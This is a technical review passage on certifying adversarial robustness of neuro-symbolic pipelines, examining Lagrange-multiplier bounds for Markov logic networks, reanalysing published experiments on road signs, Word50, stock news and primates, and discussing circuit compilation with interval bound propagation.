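1. Choose a multiplier for each sensor, either at least 0 or at most −1.
2. If λ_i is at least 0, use the lower end of sensor i's interval in the numerator and the upper end in the denominator. If λ_i is at most −1, do the reverse.
3. Ask the oracle for Z1 and Z2 at these two corners, add the charges and compute the bound.
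4. Keep the best bound so far, and repeat until the search budget runs out.

Yang and colleagues chose the multipliers by grid search or random sampling and mention gradient-based methods as an alternative. The search can be simpler, because only 0 and −1 are worth trying within the permitted range. Raising λ_i above 0 or lowering it below −1 leaves both corners unchanged and only adds a penalty to the bound. This penalty can be large, since if a sensor's odds can vary by a factor of F, overshooting 0 or −1 by s divides the guaranteed probability by F^s.

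### The stop sign with different multipliers

In the running example, the three outputs have lower limits of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, the rules have weight 3, and the exact worst case is 0.73. We assume each output can rise to 0.99.

With every multiplier at 0, the numerator uses the lower ends and the denominator the upper ends. Dividing both by the common factor e^(a+b) gives a Z1 of 38.8 and a Z2 of about 981,000. The lower bound is their ratio, 0.00004, which is useless. Most of the discrepancy comes from the world in which all three statements are true, which has a weight of 34.7 in the numerator but 970,299 in the denominator.

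With every multiplier at −1, the numerator and denominator swap corners, and the multiplier terms divide each sum by the product of the three sensors' odds. The all-true world then has weight 1 in both sums. The numerator becomes 1.011 and the denominator 1.534, which gives a lower bound of 0.66 and certifies "stop sign". With the same lower limits, the sensitivity bound in the previous section was only 0.485.

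| λ for "stop sign" | λ for "STOP" | λ for "octagon" | Guaranteed probability of "stop sign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00004 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.004 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.09 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.66 |
| −2 | −2 | −2 | 0.00002 |
| −1 | −0.9 | −0.99 | 0.73 |

One wrong multiplier is enough to lose the certificate, even if it is only slightly off. For example, moving the stop-sign multiplier from −1 to −1.1 lowers the bound from 0.66 to 0.38. Random sampling over a wide range could therefore easily miss a certificate that two calls to the oracle would have found.

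The last row uses multipliers from the range that Yang and colleagues leave out, and it gives a bound equal to the exact value. These multipliers come from the worst corner. Among the worlds there that contain a stop sign, the three statements are true with probabilities 1, 0.9 and 0.994, and good multipliers are close to the negatives of these numbers. But confirming the bound required checking all eight corners for the maximum in the denominator, so in this case it saved no computation over finding the exact answer.

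### Different photographs need different multipliers

The value −1 works well here because all the evidence favours a stop sign. In the earlier speed-limit example, the pipeline instead needs an upper limit on the probability of "stop sign". The exact limit is 0.27 when the stop-sign sensor cannot exceed 0.7 and the other two cannot exceed 0.1. If all three outputs can fall to 0.01, the lemma gives 0.41 with every multiplier at 0, which is enough to certify "not a stop sign". With every multiplier at −1, it gives 11, which is useless as a limit because a probability cannot exceed 1.

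A designer can often tighten an upper limit by bounding the probability of the opposite answer from below. In this example, setting every multiplier to 0 gives a lower limit of 0.66 for "not a stop sign", which reduces the upper limit for "stop sign" from 0.41 to 0.34. The calculation is the same except that the total weight of the worlds where the query is false replaces Z1.

A suitable starting multiplier is −1 for sensors whose intervals lie close to 1 and 0 for those whose intervals lie close to 0. The search can then switch one multiplier at a time and keep any change that improves the bound.

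### Details to correct in an implementation

The main text of Yang and colleagues' paper applies the multipliers to changes in probability, whereas the appendix applies them to changes in log-odds. The lemma holds for both, but the rule for λ_i ≤ −1 holds only for log-odds. Consider a single sensor with an interval from 0.3 to 0.99 and no rules, so that the true lower limit is 0.3. With λ = −1 and the multiplier applied to log-odds, the method returns exactly 0.3. With the multiplier applied to probability, the same choice of endpoints gives a "lower bound" of about 35.

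The appendix also treats a symmetric interval in probability as a symmetric interval in log-odds, which is correct only when the interval is centred on one half. If a sensor outputs 0.2 and can move by 0.1 either way, its log-odds can rise by 0.54 but fall by 0.81. A symmetric limit of 0.54 would cover outputs only down to about 0.13, but an attacker could lower the output to 0.1. Converting the actual endpoints of each sensor interval to log-odds avoids the error.

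The printed loop also computes a bound each time it sets one sensor's ends. Sensors later in the list may still have ends from the previous multipliers, so the bound might not be valid. The calculation should come after the inner loop, when all the ends have been set. The printed starting value of 1 is also wrong, because the loop stores the quantity as a logarithm and a probability of 1 has logarithm 0.

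### How much the bound can lose

Yang and colleagues call their bounds relatively tight in practice, but they prove tightness only for other reasoning layers, such as tree-shaped Bayesian networks. For Markov logic networks, they give no limit on the gap between the bound and the exact value.

The gap can be large even when a sensor has no influence on the answer. Suppose a pipeline also has a sensor for "the photograph was taken at night", which no rule mentions. Its output cancels from Z1/Z2 in an exact calculation, but not once the numerator and denominator can use different outputs. The table shows the factor by which this one sensor multiplies the guaranteed probability.

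| Interval of the irrelevant sensor | λ = 0 | λ = −1 | Best possible λ | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1 |

These factors multiply. If the search uses only the multipliers 0 and −1, eight irrelevant sensors with intervals from 0.90 to 0.99 would lower the bound to 0.47 even when the true probability is 1. With the best multipliers, the bound would be about 0.82. For a sensor with an interval from 0.10 to 0.90, no multiplier gives a factor above 0.60, so a longer search cannot bring the bound up to the true probability.

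A designer can remove a sensor that no rule connects to the query. A weakly connected sensor causes a similar loss, but removing it changes the answer. The word sensor in the running example is weakly connected. In any world that contains a stop sign, the word rule holds whether or not the word is present, so the rule does not restrict the word in the numerator. This accounts for nearly all of the difference between 0.66 and 0.73.

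The lemma also requires either exact values of Z1 and Z2 or limits on their errors. Yang and colleagues mention approximate inference as an option for large MLNs, but an estimate without an error limit gives no certificate. With an error limit of 10% on each sum, the bound falls from 0.66 to 0.54. With a limit of 20%, it falls to 0.44 and the certificate is lost.

### When to enumerate corners instead

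Each sensor needs its own multiplier, so trying every combination of 0 and −1 for n sensors takes 2ⁿ rounds. Checking every corner takes the same number of inferences and gives the exact answer, so it is the better choice whenever an exhaustive search over these multipliers is feasible. At one millisecond per inference, checking every corner takes about 33 seconds for 15 sensors and 17 minutes for 20.

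Multipliers become useful beyond that point because every round gives a valid bound, whereas a corner search that stops early gives no guarantee. A designer with 25 sensors can try one well-chosen set of multipliers and stop as soon as the lower bound exceeds one half.

As with the sensitivity bound, a designer can also enumerate the ends of a few sensors' ranges, keeping each of these outputs the same in the numerator and denominator, and use multipliers for the rest. The smallest resulting bound is valid for the whole box. The best sensors to enumerate are those that loosen the bound most. In the running example, enumerating only the word sensor, with the other two multipliers at −1, gives bounds of 0.72 at its lower end and 0.86 at its upper end. The guaranteed probability is therefore 0.72, almost the exact value, and computing it takes two rounds instead of checking eight corners.

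## What the MLN pipeline experiments measured

Yang and colleagues used their multiplier bound to certify pipelines on six datasets. The main results appeared in 2022, and the latest version of the appendices dates from 2023. The experiments differ in what the attacker may change and in the baseline the pipeline is compared against, so equal gains on two datasets can mean different things.

| Dataset | Sensors | What the attacker changes | Comparison without rules |
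|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 12 classes, 13 attributes | the image, for every sensor | one smoothed classifier |
| Word50 | 10 words, letters at 5 positions | the image, for every sensor | one smoothed classifier |
| Stock news | prices, percentage changes, direction | the sensors' confidences | sensors without rules |
| PrimateNet | 18 kinds of primate, 7 broader groups | the image, for 10% to 50% of the sensors | the same 25 sensors |
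| MNIST | 10 digits, 5 random attributes | the image | one smoothed classifier |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 classes, 10 random attributes | the image | one smoothed classifier |

### Road signs

The road-sign images come from GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German signs. Yang and colleagues used 14,880 images for training, 972 for validation and 3,888 for testing. Their 13 attribute sensors cover four border shapes, three border colours, three numbers (20, 50 and 120) and three kinds of content (left, right and blank). The rules, described earlier, link each class of sign to its attributes and exclude pairs of attributes of the same type.

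As with the gorilla example, the protection depends on the attacker's target. If the shape sensors still detect a triangle, the rules make the pipeline less likely to classify a construction-area sign as a stop sign. But as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the rules may not help if the target is a yield sign, which is also triangular.

They trained every network on noisy images and certified it with the same noise level σ. Certifying one photograph took 5.39 seconds, compared with the earlier estimate of more than nine hours for the exhaustive corner search. The table shows the certified accuracy they reported in 2022.

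| Method | σ | C_I = 0.12 | C_I = 0.25 | C_I = 0.50 | C_I = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One smoothed classifier | 0.12 | 90.8% | 87.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One smoothed classifier | 0.25 | 89.6% | 88.4% | 71.6% | 0.0% |
| One smoothed classifier | 0.50 | 84.0% | 80.2% | 73.2% | 61.7% |
| Pipeline with rules | 0.12 | 96.0% | 89.0% | 73.2% | 24.2% |
| Pipeline with rules | 0.25 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 49.2% |
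| Pipeline with rules | 0.50 | 89.3% | 85.4% | 75.5% | 62.5% |

With the best noise level for each perturbation bound, the pipeline raises certified accuracy from 90.8% to 96.0% at C_I = 0.12, from 88.4% to 91.0% at 0.25, from 73.2% to 75.5% at 0.50 and from 61.7% to 62.5% at 1.00. The gain shrinks from 5.2 percentage points to 0.8 as the perturbation grows. Of the images that the single classifier fails to certify, the pipeline recovers more than half at the smallest bound but only about 2% at the largest.

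This pattern is expected if the rules are responsible, because a larger perturbation widens the intervals of the attribute sensors as well as those of the class sensors, so the evidence the rules use is less reliable.

The gain at C_I = 1.00 is about 31 of the 3,888 test images. Sampling error on this difference is about 1.1 points if the two methods' errors are unrelated, so the 0.8-point gain could easily be chance. The gains at the two smallest bounds are too large to be explained by sampling error. But networks that differ only in their random starting values can also differ in certified robustness. Asked about error bars over repeated runs, Yang and colleagues cite only the 99.9% confidence of their certificates. That figure describes the noise sampling on a given set of networks, and a second training run could still give different results.

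### Three results that the described method does not explain

In three cells of the table (σ = 0.12 with C_I = 0.50 and 1.00, and σ = 0.25 with C_I = 1.00), the single classifier certifies none of the test images, while the pipeline certifies between 24.2% and 73.2% of them. Yang and colleagues attribute the zeros to the loose statistical test used in smoothing. They present the pipeline's results as an advantage for a designer who underestimates the attacker and chooses too little noise.

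The sampling limit explains the zeros. With 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ, and these cells require between 4.0σ and 8.3σ. But the same limit applies to each of the pipeline's sensors, and slightly more strictly because 25 sensors share one failure probability. The next table shows the best interval any sensor can have with 100,000 copies, which it reaches only if the network outputs "true" on every copy.

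| σ | C_I | Best possible sensor interval | Certified by the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.33 to 1.00 | 73.2% |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.39 to 1.00 | 49.2% |
| 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.000002 to 1.00 | 24.2% |

If a sensor outputs "false" on every copy, its interval is this one reflected about one half. Every sensor's interval therefore contains one half for every photograph.

This leaves the rules almost no information to use. The certificate must cover the case where all 25 sensors output exactly one half. The reasoning layer then receives the same inputs for every photograph, so it must give the same answer for all of them. If the classes are mutually exclusive, at most one can have a probability above one half, and only photographs of that class can be correctly certified. If the classes were also equally common, certified accuracy could not exceed 8%. For it to reach 73.2%, almost three-quarters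 of the test images would have to show the same kind of sign.

The printed rules are even less favourable because they can never raise a class's probability above its sensor's output. With them, the pipeline could not certify any photograph in these three cells.

More noisy copies would not solve the problem. At σ = 0.12 and C_I = 0.50, a sensor would need about 660,000 copies for its interval to stay above one half. At C_I = 1.00, it would need about 2.6 × 10¹⁷, which is impossible in practice.

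Yang and colleagues write in their appendix on Word50 that the attacker in the road-sign setting can perturb the main model and all the attribute sensors. This rules out another possible explanation, that the attacker could reach only some of the sensors, as in the primate experiments.

The treatment of confidence limits could also produce this pattern. The pipeline's sensors output average probabilities, whereas the standard test for a single classifier counts votes and allows for sampling error. If a program put the measured averages straight into the smoothing formula, with no allowance for error, a sensor with a measured average of 0.9999999 would have a lower limit of 0.85 at σ = 0.12 and C_I = 0.50, which is above one half. At C_I = 1.00, the lower limit would stay above one half only if the computer stored the average as exactly 1, in which case the formula returns an interval of zero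 width. Intervals computed this way would not be valid certificates.

There is no direct evidence that this happened. Yang and colleagues state that they kept the pipeline's total failure probability at 0.001 and give the share allotted to each sensor. They do not report the number of noisy copies or the formula for the sensors' confidence limits, so their published description does not explain the three results. The best results at each perturbation bound come from other cells, but the same certification procedure presumably produced the whole table, so the doubt extends to the smaller gains.

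### Word50

When each method uses its best noise level, the gains are much larger on Word50 than on road signs. Each Word50 input is a word spelled out in five small images of distorted letters on a cluttered background. Yang and colleagues used ten of the fifty words, with 2,049 training examples and 423 test examples. One network classifies the whole word, and five others each identify the letter at one position. Rules of weight 2 specify which letters each word contains, and hard rules forbid two different letters at the same position.

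| C_I | Best single classifier | Best pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 58.2% | 95.0% |
| 0.25 | 49.2% | 90.8% |
| 0.50 | 25.3% | 69.3% |
| 1.00 | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Letters are much stronger evidence for a word than attributes are for a road sign. Two of the ten words, "snack" and "macaw", differ at all five positions, so an attacker who wants to turn one into the other has to overcome evidence from every letter network as well as the word network. Several road signs, by contrast, share a shape or a colour.

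The experiment may also understate this advantage, because it lets the attacker use a separate perturbation of the full size against each network. If each letter network sees only its own letter, a real attacker would have to divide one perturbation among them. With an even split over five letters, each network would face a perturbation 45% of the full size.

However, the certificate does not appear to cover one step of the pipeline. Each letter network chooses among 26 letters, but the reasoning layer receives only the two most probable, which reduces the number of inputs from 140 to 20. A perturbation could push the correct letter out of the top two and so change which rules the reasoning layer contains. The appendix describes no proof that the top two letters stay the same. Without one, the certificate covers only changes in the probabilities of the letters already selected.

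The printed rules also do not explain the gains. A word appears only on the left of its rules, so its probability after reasoning cannot exceed the word network's output. The pipeline could therefore certify a word only where the word network's interval lay above one half. To raise certified accuracy from 58.2% to 95.0%, it would need either a much better word network or a constraint such as "exactly one of the ten words is correct". The experiment gives no separate result for the pipeline's word network.

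Word50 also has results beyond the sampling limit. At σ = 0.12 and C_I = 0.50, the single classifier certifies nothing and the pipeline certifies 30.7%. At σ = 0.25 and C_I = 1.00, the single classifier again certifies nothing and the pipeline certifies 2.8%. At σ = 0.12 and C_I = 1.00, the pipeline certifies no words, although it certified 24.2% of road signs at the same settings.

### Stock news

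For the stock-news experiment, Yang and colleagues selected 4,810 articles from 2006 to 2013 about nine companies. The sensors are BERT language models fine-tuned to extract prices, percentages and directions, which the arithmetic rules described earlier compare.

In this experiment, Yang and colleagues certified only the reasoning layer because they saw no good way to certify a sensor against changes in words. They assumed that the sensor's confidence could change by up to C_S and did not have the attacker alter the text.

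| C_S | Without rules (2022) | With rules (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 94.7% | 100.0% |
| 0.9 | 38.4% | 58.8% |

The experiments measured what the rules contribute for an assumed amount of damage to the sensors. Because they did not measure how many words an attacker would have to change to cause that damage, their results have no counterpart to the perturbation bound C_I.

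The attack is also weaker than the latest description suggests. According to the April 2023 appendix, the attacker can change every sensor's confidence by up to C_S in either direction. With C_S = 0.5, the confidence in a correct price could fall from 1.00 to 0.50, and the confidence in a wrong one could rise from zero to 0.50. No answer could then be certified without rules, yet the table reports 94.7%.

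In the February 2023 version, Yang and colleagues describe a weaker attack that fits the results better. It lowers only the highest confidence in each group of sensors and leaves the competing candidates unchanged. Even with C_S = 0.9, a correct price can fall from 0.99 to 0.09 and still rank above candidates with confidences close to zero. The 20-point gain at C_S = 0.9 therefore applies to an attacker who can lower the leading candidate's confidence but cannot raise a competitor's.

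Anyone reimplementing the experiment should use the percentage rule in the main text, which is correct. The formula in the appendix has its sign reversed, so a 4% rise from $50 gives $48.

### Primates

PrimateNet is the only image experiment that compares the same sensors with and without rules. It uses 18 categories from ImageNet, such as gorilla and baboon, and seven broader groups, such as ape and monkey. Each of these 25 classes has its own sensor, built on a pre-trained network. The reasoning layer has 22 hierarchy rules, such as "gorilla ⇒ great ape", and 35 exclusion rules.

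The attacker can perturb the input of only a chosen share of the sensors, and the others receive the original photograph. This assumption favors the defender in a pipeline whose sensors all receive the same photograph. It would be more realistic for a system with several cameras, where an attacker might tamper with only some of the images.

Yang and colleagues also tested each kind of rule separately. The table gives their results for σ = 0.25 and C_I = 0.25. Each figure is the share of yes-or-no answers about categories and groups that are correct and certified.

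| Share of sensors attacked | No rules | Hierarchy only | Exclusion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.1% | 77.7% | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| 20% | 53.0% | 68.1% | 60.0% | 76.1% |
| 30% | 52.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 72.2% |
| 50% | 52.4% | 49.2% | 41.3% | 60.3% |

With both kinds of rule, the gain falls from 32 points to 8 as the share of attacked sensors grows. With only one kind, the rules lower the result once the attacker reaches half the sensors, and exclusion rules alone lower it by 11 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that incomplete knowledge can make a pipeline less robust than no knowledge.

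Doubling the perturbation bound to 0.50 lowered the figure without rules to about 20%. The full set of rules raised it to 76.2% when the attacker reached 10% of the sensors and to 34.2% when the attacker reached half. The rules also improved accuracy on unperturbed photographs by 0.3 to 0.6 points, depending on the noise level.

However, the appendix does not specify which sensors the figures average over. The result without rules hardly changes with the share of sensors attacked, which suggests that it averages over the attacked sensors only. An average over all 25 would be about 91% when the attacker reaches 10% of them, because the rest would keep their ordinary accuracy of about 96%. The rules bring a large gain if the pipeline's 85.0% also averages over the attacked sensors only, but they reduce robustness if it averages over all 25. The more natural reading is that both columns use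 the same average.

The rules also make some wrong answers provably stable. When the attacker reaches 20% of the sensors at σ = 0.25 and C_I = 0.25, the pipeline with both kinds of rule certifies 89.5% of answers, but only 76.1% are both certified and correct, so 13.4% are certified mistakes. Without rules, the two figures are identical in all 24 settings tested, which would mean that no certified answer was wrong. That is surprising because the sensors misclassify about 4% of unperturbed photographs, and at least a few of those errors should have high confidence.

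### Random attributes on MNIST and CIFAR-10

MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 have no obvious rules, so Yang and colleagues invented some. For MNIST they created five artificial attributes and randomly assigned each to four digits, so that every digit has two. For CIFAR-10 they created ten, each assigned to between three and seven classes. The rules link each class to its attributes and make the classes mutually exclusive. Both the pipeline and the single classifier use consistency training, which encourages a network to give the same answer on different noisy copies of an input.

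| C_I | MNIST, one classifier | MNIST, pipeline | CIFAR-10, one classifier | CIFAR-10, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 99.5% | 99.6% | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 98.2% | 68.8% | 70.4% |
| 0.50 | 98.0% | 97.6% | 57.4% | 56.2% |
| 1.00 | 93.0% | 93.5% | 36.2% | 37.4% |
| 1.50 | 78.5% | 78.9% | 22.9% | 25.2% |
| 2.00 | 41.7% | 43.2% | 16.6% | 18.8% |

The pipeline is usually ahead, by at most 2.3 points, but falls behind at C_I = 0.50 on both datasets and at 0.25 on MNIST. Single networks have since overtaken it on CIFAR-10, including one that uses the diffusion-based smoothing described earlier and certifies 62.8% of images at a radius of 0.5.

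The random attributes contain no knowledge about digits or photographs, so any improvement they bring must come from the extra networks and the redundancy among their answers. On CIFAR-10, this improvement is 1.6 points at C_I = 0.25 and 1.2 points at 1.00. The road-sign pipeline, with true rules about shapes and colours, gained 2.6 and 0.8 points at the same bounds. The datasets and training methods differ, so the road-sign rules may still have helped, but a gain of one or two points is not evidence that knowledge helped, since random attributes can produce one too.

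### Rules or extra networks

The road-sign comparison is between one classifier and a pipeline with 25 networks, 13 additional sets of labels and the rules. The additional labels alone could affect the result, because a network that recognises octagons is trained on labels for a feature that the sign classifier would have to learn without them. The sensors for individual classes may also be easier to certify than a single network that chooses among twelve.

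A direct test of the rules' contribution would be to certify the pipeline's own 12 class sensors without rules on the same test images. If they reached 96.0% at C_I = 0.12, the rules would have contributed nothing. This is a serious possibility because the printed rules cannot raise the probability of a class. Testing an ensemble of 25 sign classifiers would show how much of the result comes from the number of networks, and testing a pipeline with the attributes assigned to the wrong signs would show whether the content of the rules matters. Yang and colleagues report none of these tests for road signs.

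The pipeline also uses more computation than the baseline, because it runs 25 networks on each noisy copy of a photograph and the baseline runs one. With the same budget, a single classifier of similar size could process 2.5 million copies instead of 100,000, which would raise its sampling limit from 3.8σ to about 4.5σ. It could then certify some images in two of the three cells where the baseline now scores zero (σ = 0.12 with C_I = 0.50, and σ = 0.25 with C_I = 1.00).

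PrimateNet comes closest to isolating the effect of the rules, because it changes only the rules and keeps the same sensors. Its results support the claim that a full set of rules helps when the attacker cannot perturb most sensors, provided that both averages cover the same sensors. They do not show whether rules help when one perturbation reaches every sensor, as happens on the road.

No independent replication of these experiments is known. Later work on pipelines with approximate reasoning used the same road-sign and Word50 data and added ensembles to the comparison, but it used a different certificate, so its results cannot explain the 2022 figures. The original code is public, and rerunning it while recording the number of noisy copies, every sensor's interval and the certified accuracy of the class sensors alone could resolve much of the uncertainty.

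## Compiling rules into a circuit and verifying the whole system

The multiplier method handles the networks and the rules separately, and it needs an inference procedure it can call repeatedly. Manginas and colleagues instead turn the rules into extra arithmetic layers on top of the networks. Neural network verifiers can then bound the final probability directly from the perturbed image.

### One graph from pixels to answer

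The method has three steps:

1. Compile the rules into an arithmetic circuit, as described earlier. Manginas and colleagues use a sentential decision diagram, a type of graph whose structure makes counting easy.
2. Join the outputs of all the networks into one list and connect it to the inputs of the circuit.
3. Export the result as a single file in ONNX, the standard format for network verifiers, and ask a verifier for the lowest and highest output under the allowed perturbations.

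Each new image then takes one pass through the networks and the circuit. The limits are valid but can be wider than necessary, so the verifier may fail to certify a safe image.

Manginas and colleagues used auto_LiRPA, a library that can bound most graphs of this kind, as the verifier and ran it with interval bound propagation (IBP). With IBP, bounding the final output without a separate step for the sensors is only a convenience, though they present it as an advantage. IBP passes a single interval for each network output into the circuit, so the circuit receives the same box of sensor intervals as it would if the two parts were verified one after the other.

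### The driving example with intervals

The driving example introduced earlier has one network that looks for a red light and a car in front, and another that chooses between accelerating and braking. Let b, c and r be the outputs for braking, a car in front and a red light. Accelerating then has probability 1 − b, so the earlier formula for the probability that the rules hold becomes

b + (1 − b)(1 − c)(1 − r).

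With b = 0.7, c = 0.8 and r = 0.6, the values in the paper's illustration, this is 0.724.

"Accelerate" and "brake" come from a single choice, so the usual weighted model count would count that choice twice and give 0.497, just below the 0.5 needed for a certificate. The paper's circuit avoids this by giving a false action statement a weight of 1 instead of 1 − p. A designer has to use the same weighting for any network that picks one of several options.

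Now suppose that a perturbation can move b between 0.6 and 0.9, c between 0.7 and 0.9, and r between 0.5 and 0.7. Write q for (1 − c)(1 − r), the probability that nothing is in the way, which lies between 0.03 and 0.15. Raising either b or q can only raise the result, so the exact limits are

- lower: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.612
- upper: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.915

IBP treats "accelerate" as a separate quantity between 0.1 and 0.4. It computes a lower limit of 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.603 and an upper limit of 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.960. The upper limit combines a braking probability of 0.9 with an accelerating probability of 0.4, which the network can never output together.

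The certificate still holds in this case because 0.603 is above one half. If b could fall to 0.49, the certificate would fail because IBP would give a lower limit of 0.493, even though the exact limit would be 0.505.

### Recovering the lost dependence

IBP goes wrong in the example because b appears twice in the calculation and IBP allows it a different value each time. The corner search described earlier has the same weakness unless it also requires the two action probabilities to sum to one.

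Sometimes it is enough to rewrite the formula. The rules fail only if the vehicle doesn't brake and there is a car or a red light ahead, so the same probability is

1 − (1 − b)(1 − (1 − c)(1 − r)).

Each output now appears once, so interval arithmetic is exact for this formula. Some sets of rules can't be written this way. In the stop-sign example, raising the stop-sign sensor's output can make it more or less likely that both rules hold, depending on the other two sensors. If a formula built from AND, OR and NOT mentioned the stop sign only once, the effect would always be in the same direction, so no such formula exists for these rules.

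Linear relaxation is a more general remedy. *Verified SHAP* (2026) notes that it is exact for chains of linear functions. Circuits also contain products, so the verifier has to replace each product with linear limits, and more than one choice of limits is valid. In the driving example, the probability equals b + q − bq. One valid replacement for bq gives an upper limit of 0.85b + 0.1q + 0.135, which is at most 0.915, the probability's exact maximum. Another gives 0.97b + 0.4q + 0.018, which can reach 0.951.

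| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.612 | 0.915 |
| IBP on the original circuit | 0.603 | 0.960 |
| IBP on the rewritten formula | 0.612 | 0.915 |
| Linear limits, well chosen | 0.612 | 0.915 |
| Linear limits, badly chosen | 0.612 | 0.951 |

Although this small example cannot show it, a verifier can also carry linear limits back through the networks to the pixels. This lets it use the fact that all the sensors see the same altered image, information that IBP discards at the first layer.

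### Adding handwritten digits

Manginas and colleagues tested how the method scales with the rules on a task in which a network reads several handwritten MNIST digits and the circuit computes the probability of each possible sum. The network stays the same, but the circuit grows with the number of digits. Two digits can make 17 in two ways, and five digits can make it in 4,335.

They compared their method with a hybrid that runs IBP on the network and then uses Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to find the circuit's exact extremes. The table shows the results for a perturbation of 0.001 to every pixel. The limits on the probability of the correct sum are averages. The last column is our estimate, based on the two-digit result, of the share of sums that would be verified if each digit had to pass independently.

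| Digits | Limits, IBP throughout | Limits, exact solver | Verified, IBP throughout | Verified, exact solver | Expected from single digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.871 to 0.982 | 0.871 to 0.981 | 90.60% | 90.60% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 0.815 to 0.974 | 0.815 to 0.972 | 86.11% | 86.17% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 0.763 to 0.965 | 0.764 to 0.962 | 81.21% | 81.33% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 0.716 to 0.958 | 0.731 to 0.928 | 76.67% | 78.31% | 78.1% |

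The share verified falls with every added digit, and the last column accounts for nearly all of the fall. A sum is right only if every digit is right, apart from rare cases where two errors cancel. Addition gives the pipeline no way to check one digit against another, so each new digit is one more thing for the attacker to change. In the stop-sign rules, by contrast, the octagon and the word are additional evidence for the same answer.

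The approximation worsens the results very little up to four digits. At five digits the gap grows to 1.6 percentage points (76.67% versus 78.31%), but this is hard to interpret. The test set contains 2,000 five-digit sums, so every share should be a multiple of 0.05%, and neither of these is. The four-digit shares aren't possible for a full test set either. The figures may cover only part of the test set or average several runs.

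Manginas and colleagues plot the running times on a logarithmic chart instead of listing them. The time for the hybrid method grows exponentially faster as digits are added. Each experiment had a limit of 72 hours:

- At a perturbation of 0.01, the hybrid method verified nothing within the limit for five or six digits.
- At 0.001, it got through less than 5% of the six-digit sums.
- IBP finished every experiment on a single processor thread, while Gurobi could use up to 1,024.

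These timeouts reflect the limits of a general-purpose solver more than the difficulty of digit addition. If the circuit treats the ten outputs for a digit as one choice, as the driving circuit does for its two actions, the probability of a sum is a total of products with no subtractions. Raising any output then cannot lower that probability, so the worst corner of the box has every output at its lower end, and IBP evaluates exactly that corner. The small gap in the table therefore suggests that the solver also used the fact that the ten probabilities sum to one, or that the circuit contained subtractions. The paper mentions neither. Rules with exclusions and exceptions would be a harder test of the approximation.

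Manginas and colleagues also tried Marabou, an exact solver for neural networks. It could not process the complete system because it did not support several necessary operations, including softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. On the digit network alone, it took 314 seconds per image.

### Dashcam images

The other experiment applied the driving rules to ROAD-R, a dataset of 22 dashcam videos with labels for what other road users are doing. Manginas and colleagues took a frame every two seconds and kept the 3,143 that obeyed the rules, each 240 × 320 pixels. They trained two six-layer networks, an object detector and an action network, on 80% of the images. On the rest, the object detector was 97.2% accurate and the action network 96.3%. An image counts as verified if the probability that the rules hold stays above one half under every allowed perturbation.

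| Largest change to a pixel value | Verified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% | 0.091 s |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% | 0.092 s |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% | 0.091 s |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% | 0.092 s |
| 0.001 | 0.00% | 0.092 s |

The running time is impressive for images with 230,400 input values, but the perturbations are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one step on the standard 256-level brightness scale is about 0.004. The largest perturbation in the table is a quarter of that step, too small for an ordinary image file to record.

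This comes from the networks rather than the rules. The driving circuit is so small that solving it exactly gave almost the same results. Both networks were trained in the ordinary way, and IBP gives very loose bounds on such networks.

Other methods can also certify perturbations of this size. Changing all 230,400 values by 0.001 gives a Euclidean length of 0.48, which a smoothing certificate with a radius of 0.5 would cover. The best smoothed classifier described earlier certified 74% of its ImageNet test images at this radius. The task and networks differ, so the same share can't be expected on ROAD-R, but a designer could smooth the two driving networks, compute their intervals and feed those into the circuit.

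### Rules as a property and rules as a defence

In the driving experiment, the rules are the property the verifier checks. They don't correct the networks' outputs, so the experiment cannot show whether rules make a system more robust.

A system can also be certified for this property and still behave dangerously. Suppose an attack hides a red light from the detector and the action network chooses to accelerate. If b, c and r are all 0.05, the rules hold with probability 0.91, because the detector's outputs indicate a clear road. An action network that always brakes would satisfy the rules with probability 1 for every image.

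To use the rules as a defence, the pipeline must output the probability of an answer given that the rules hold, which it computes by dividing one count by another. IBP's bounds can loosen far more in this division than in the driving example. Take the stop-sign pipeline with hard rules, where the three sensors have lower limits of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9 and a shared upper limit of 0.99. The count for worlds with a stop sign is at least 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. IBP's upper bound on the count for all worlds is 1.05, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Dividing 0.27 by 1.05 gives a guaranteed probability of 0.26 for "stop sign", which is too low for a certificate.

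Compiling separate circuits for the worlds with and without a stop sign gives a better limit. The count without a stop sign is at most 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the odds of a stop sign are at least 0.27/0.07 = 3.86, a probability of 0.79. This is the exact worst case because both counts reach their worst values at the same corner. For other rules the corners can differ, and the limit would again be too low. Manginas and colleagues tested only undivided counts.

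### Solvers for programs that contain networks

Before the circuit method, researchers mostly used exact solvers to verify neuro-symbolic systems. Their tools let users specify properties that the circuit method can't express, but don't handle probabilistic reasoning.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, put a second network into the specification because it is hard to describe a stop sign in terms of pixels. If g is a network trained to detect stop signs and f is the one that drives the car, the property becomes "if g detects a stop sign, f must decelerate". Their tool translates both networks and the property into one set of logical constraints, and a modified version of Marabou searches for an input that violates the property.

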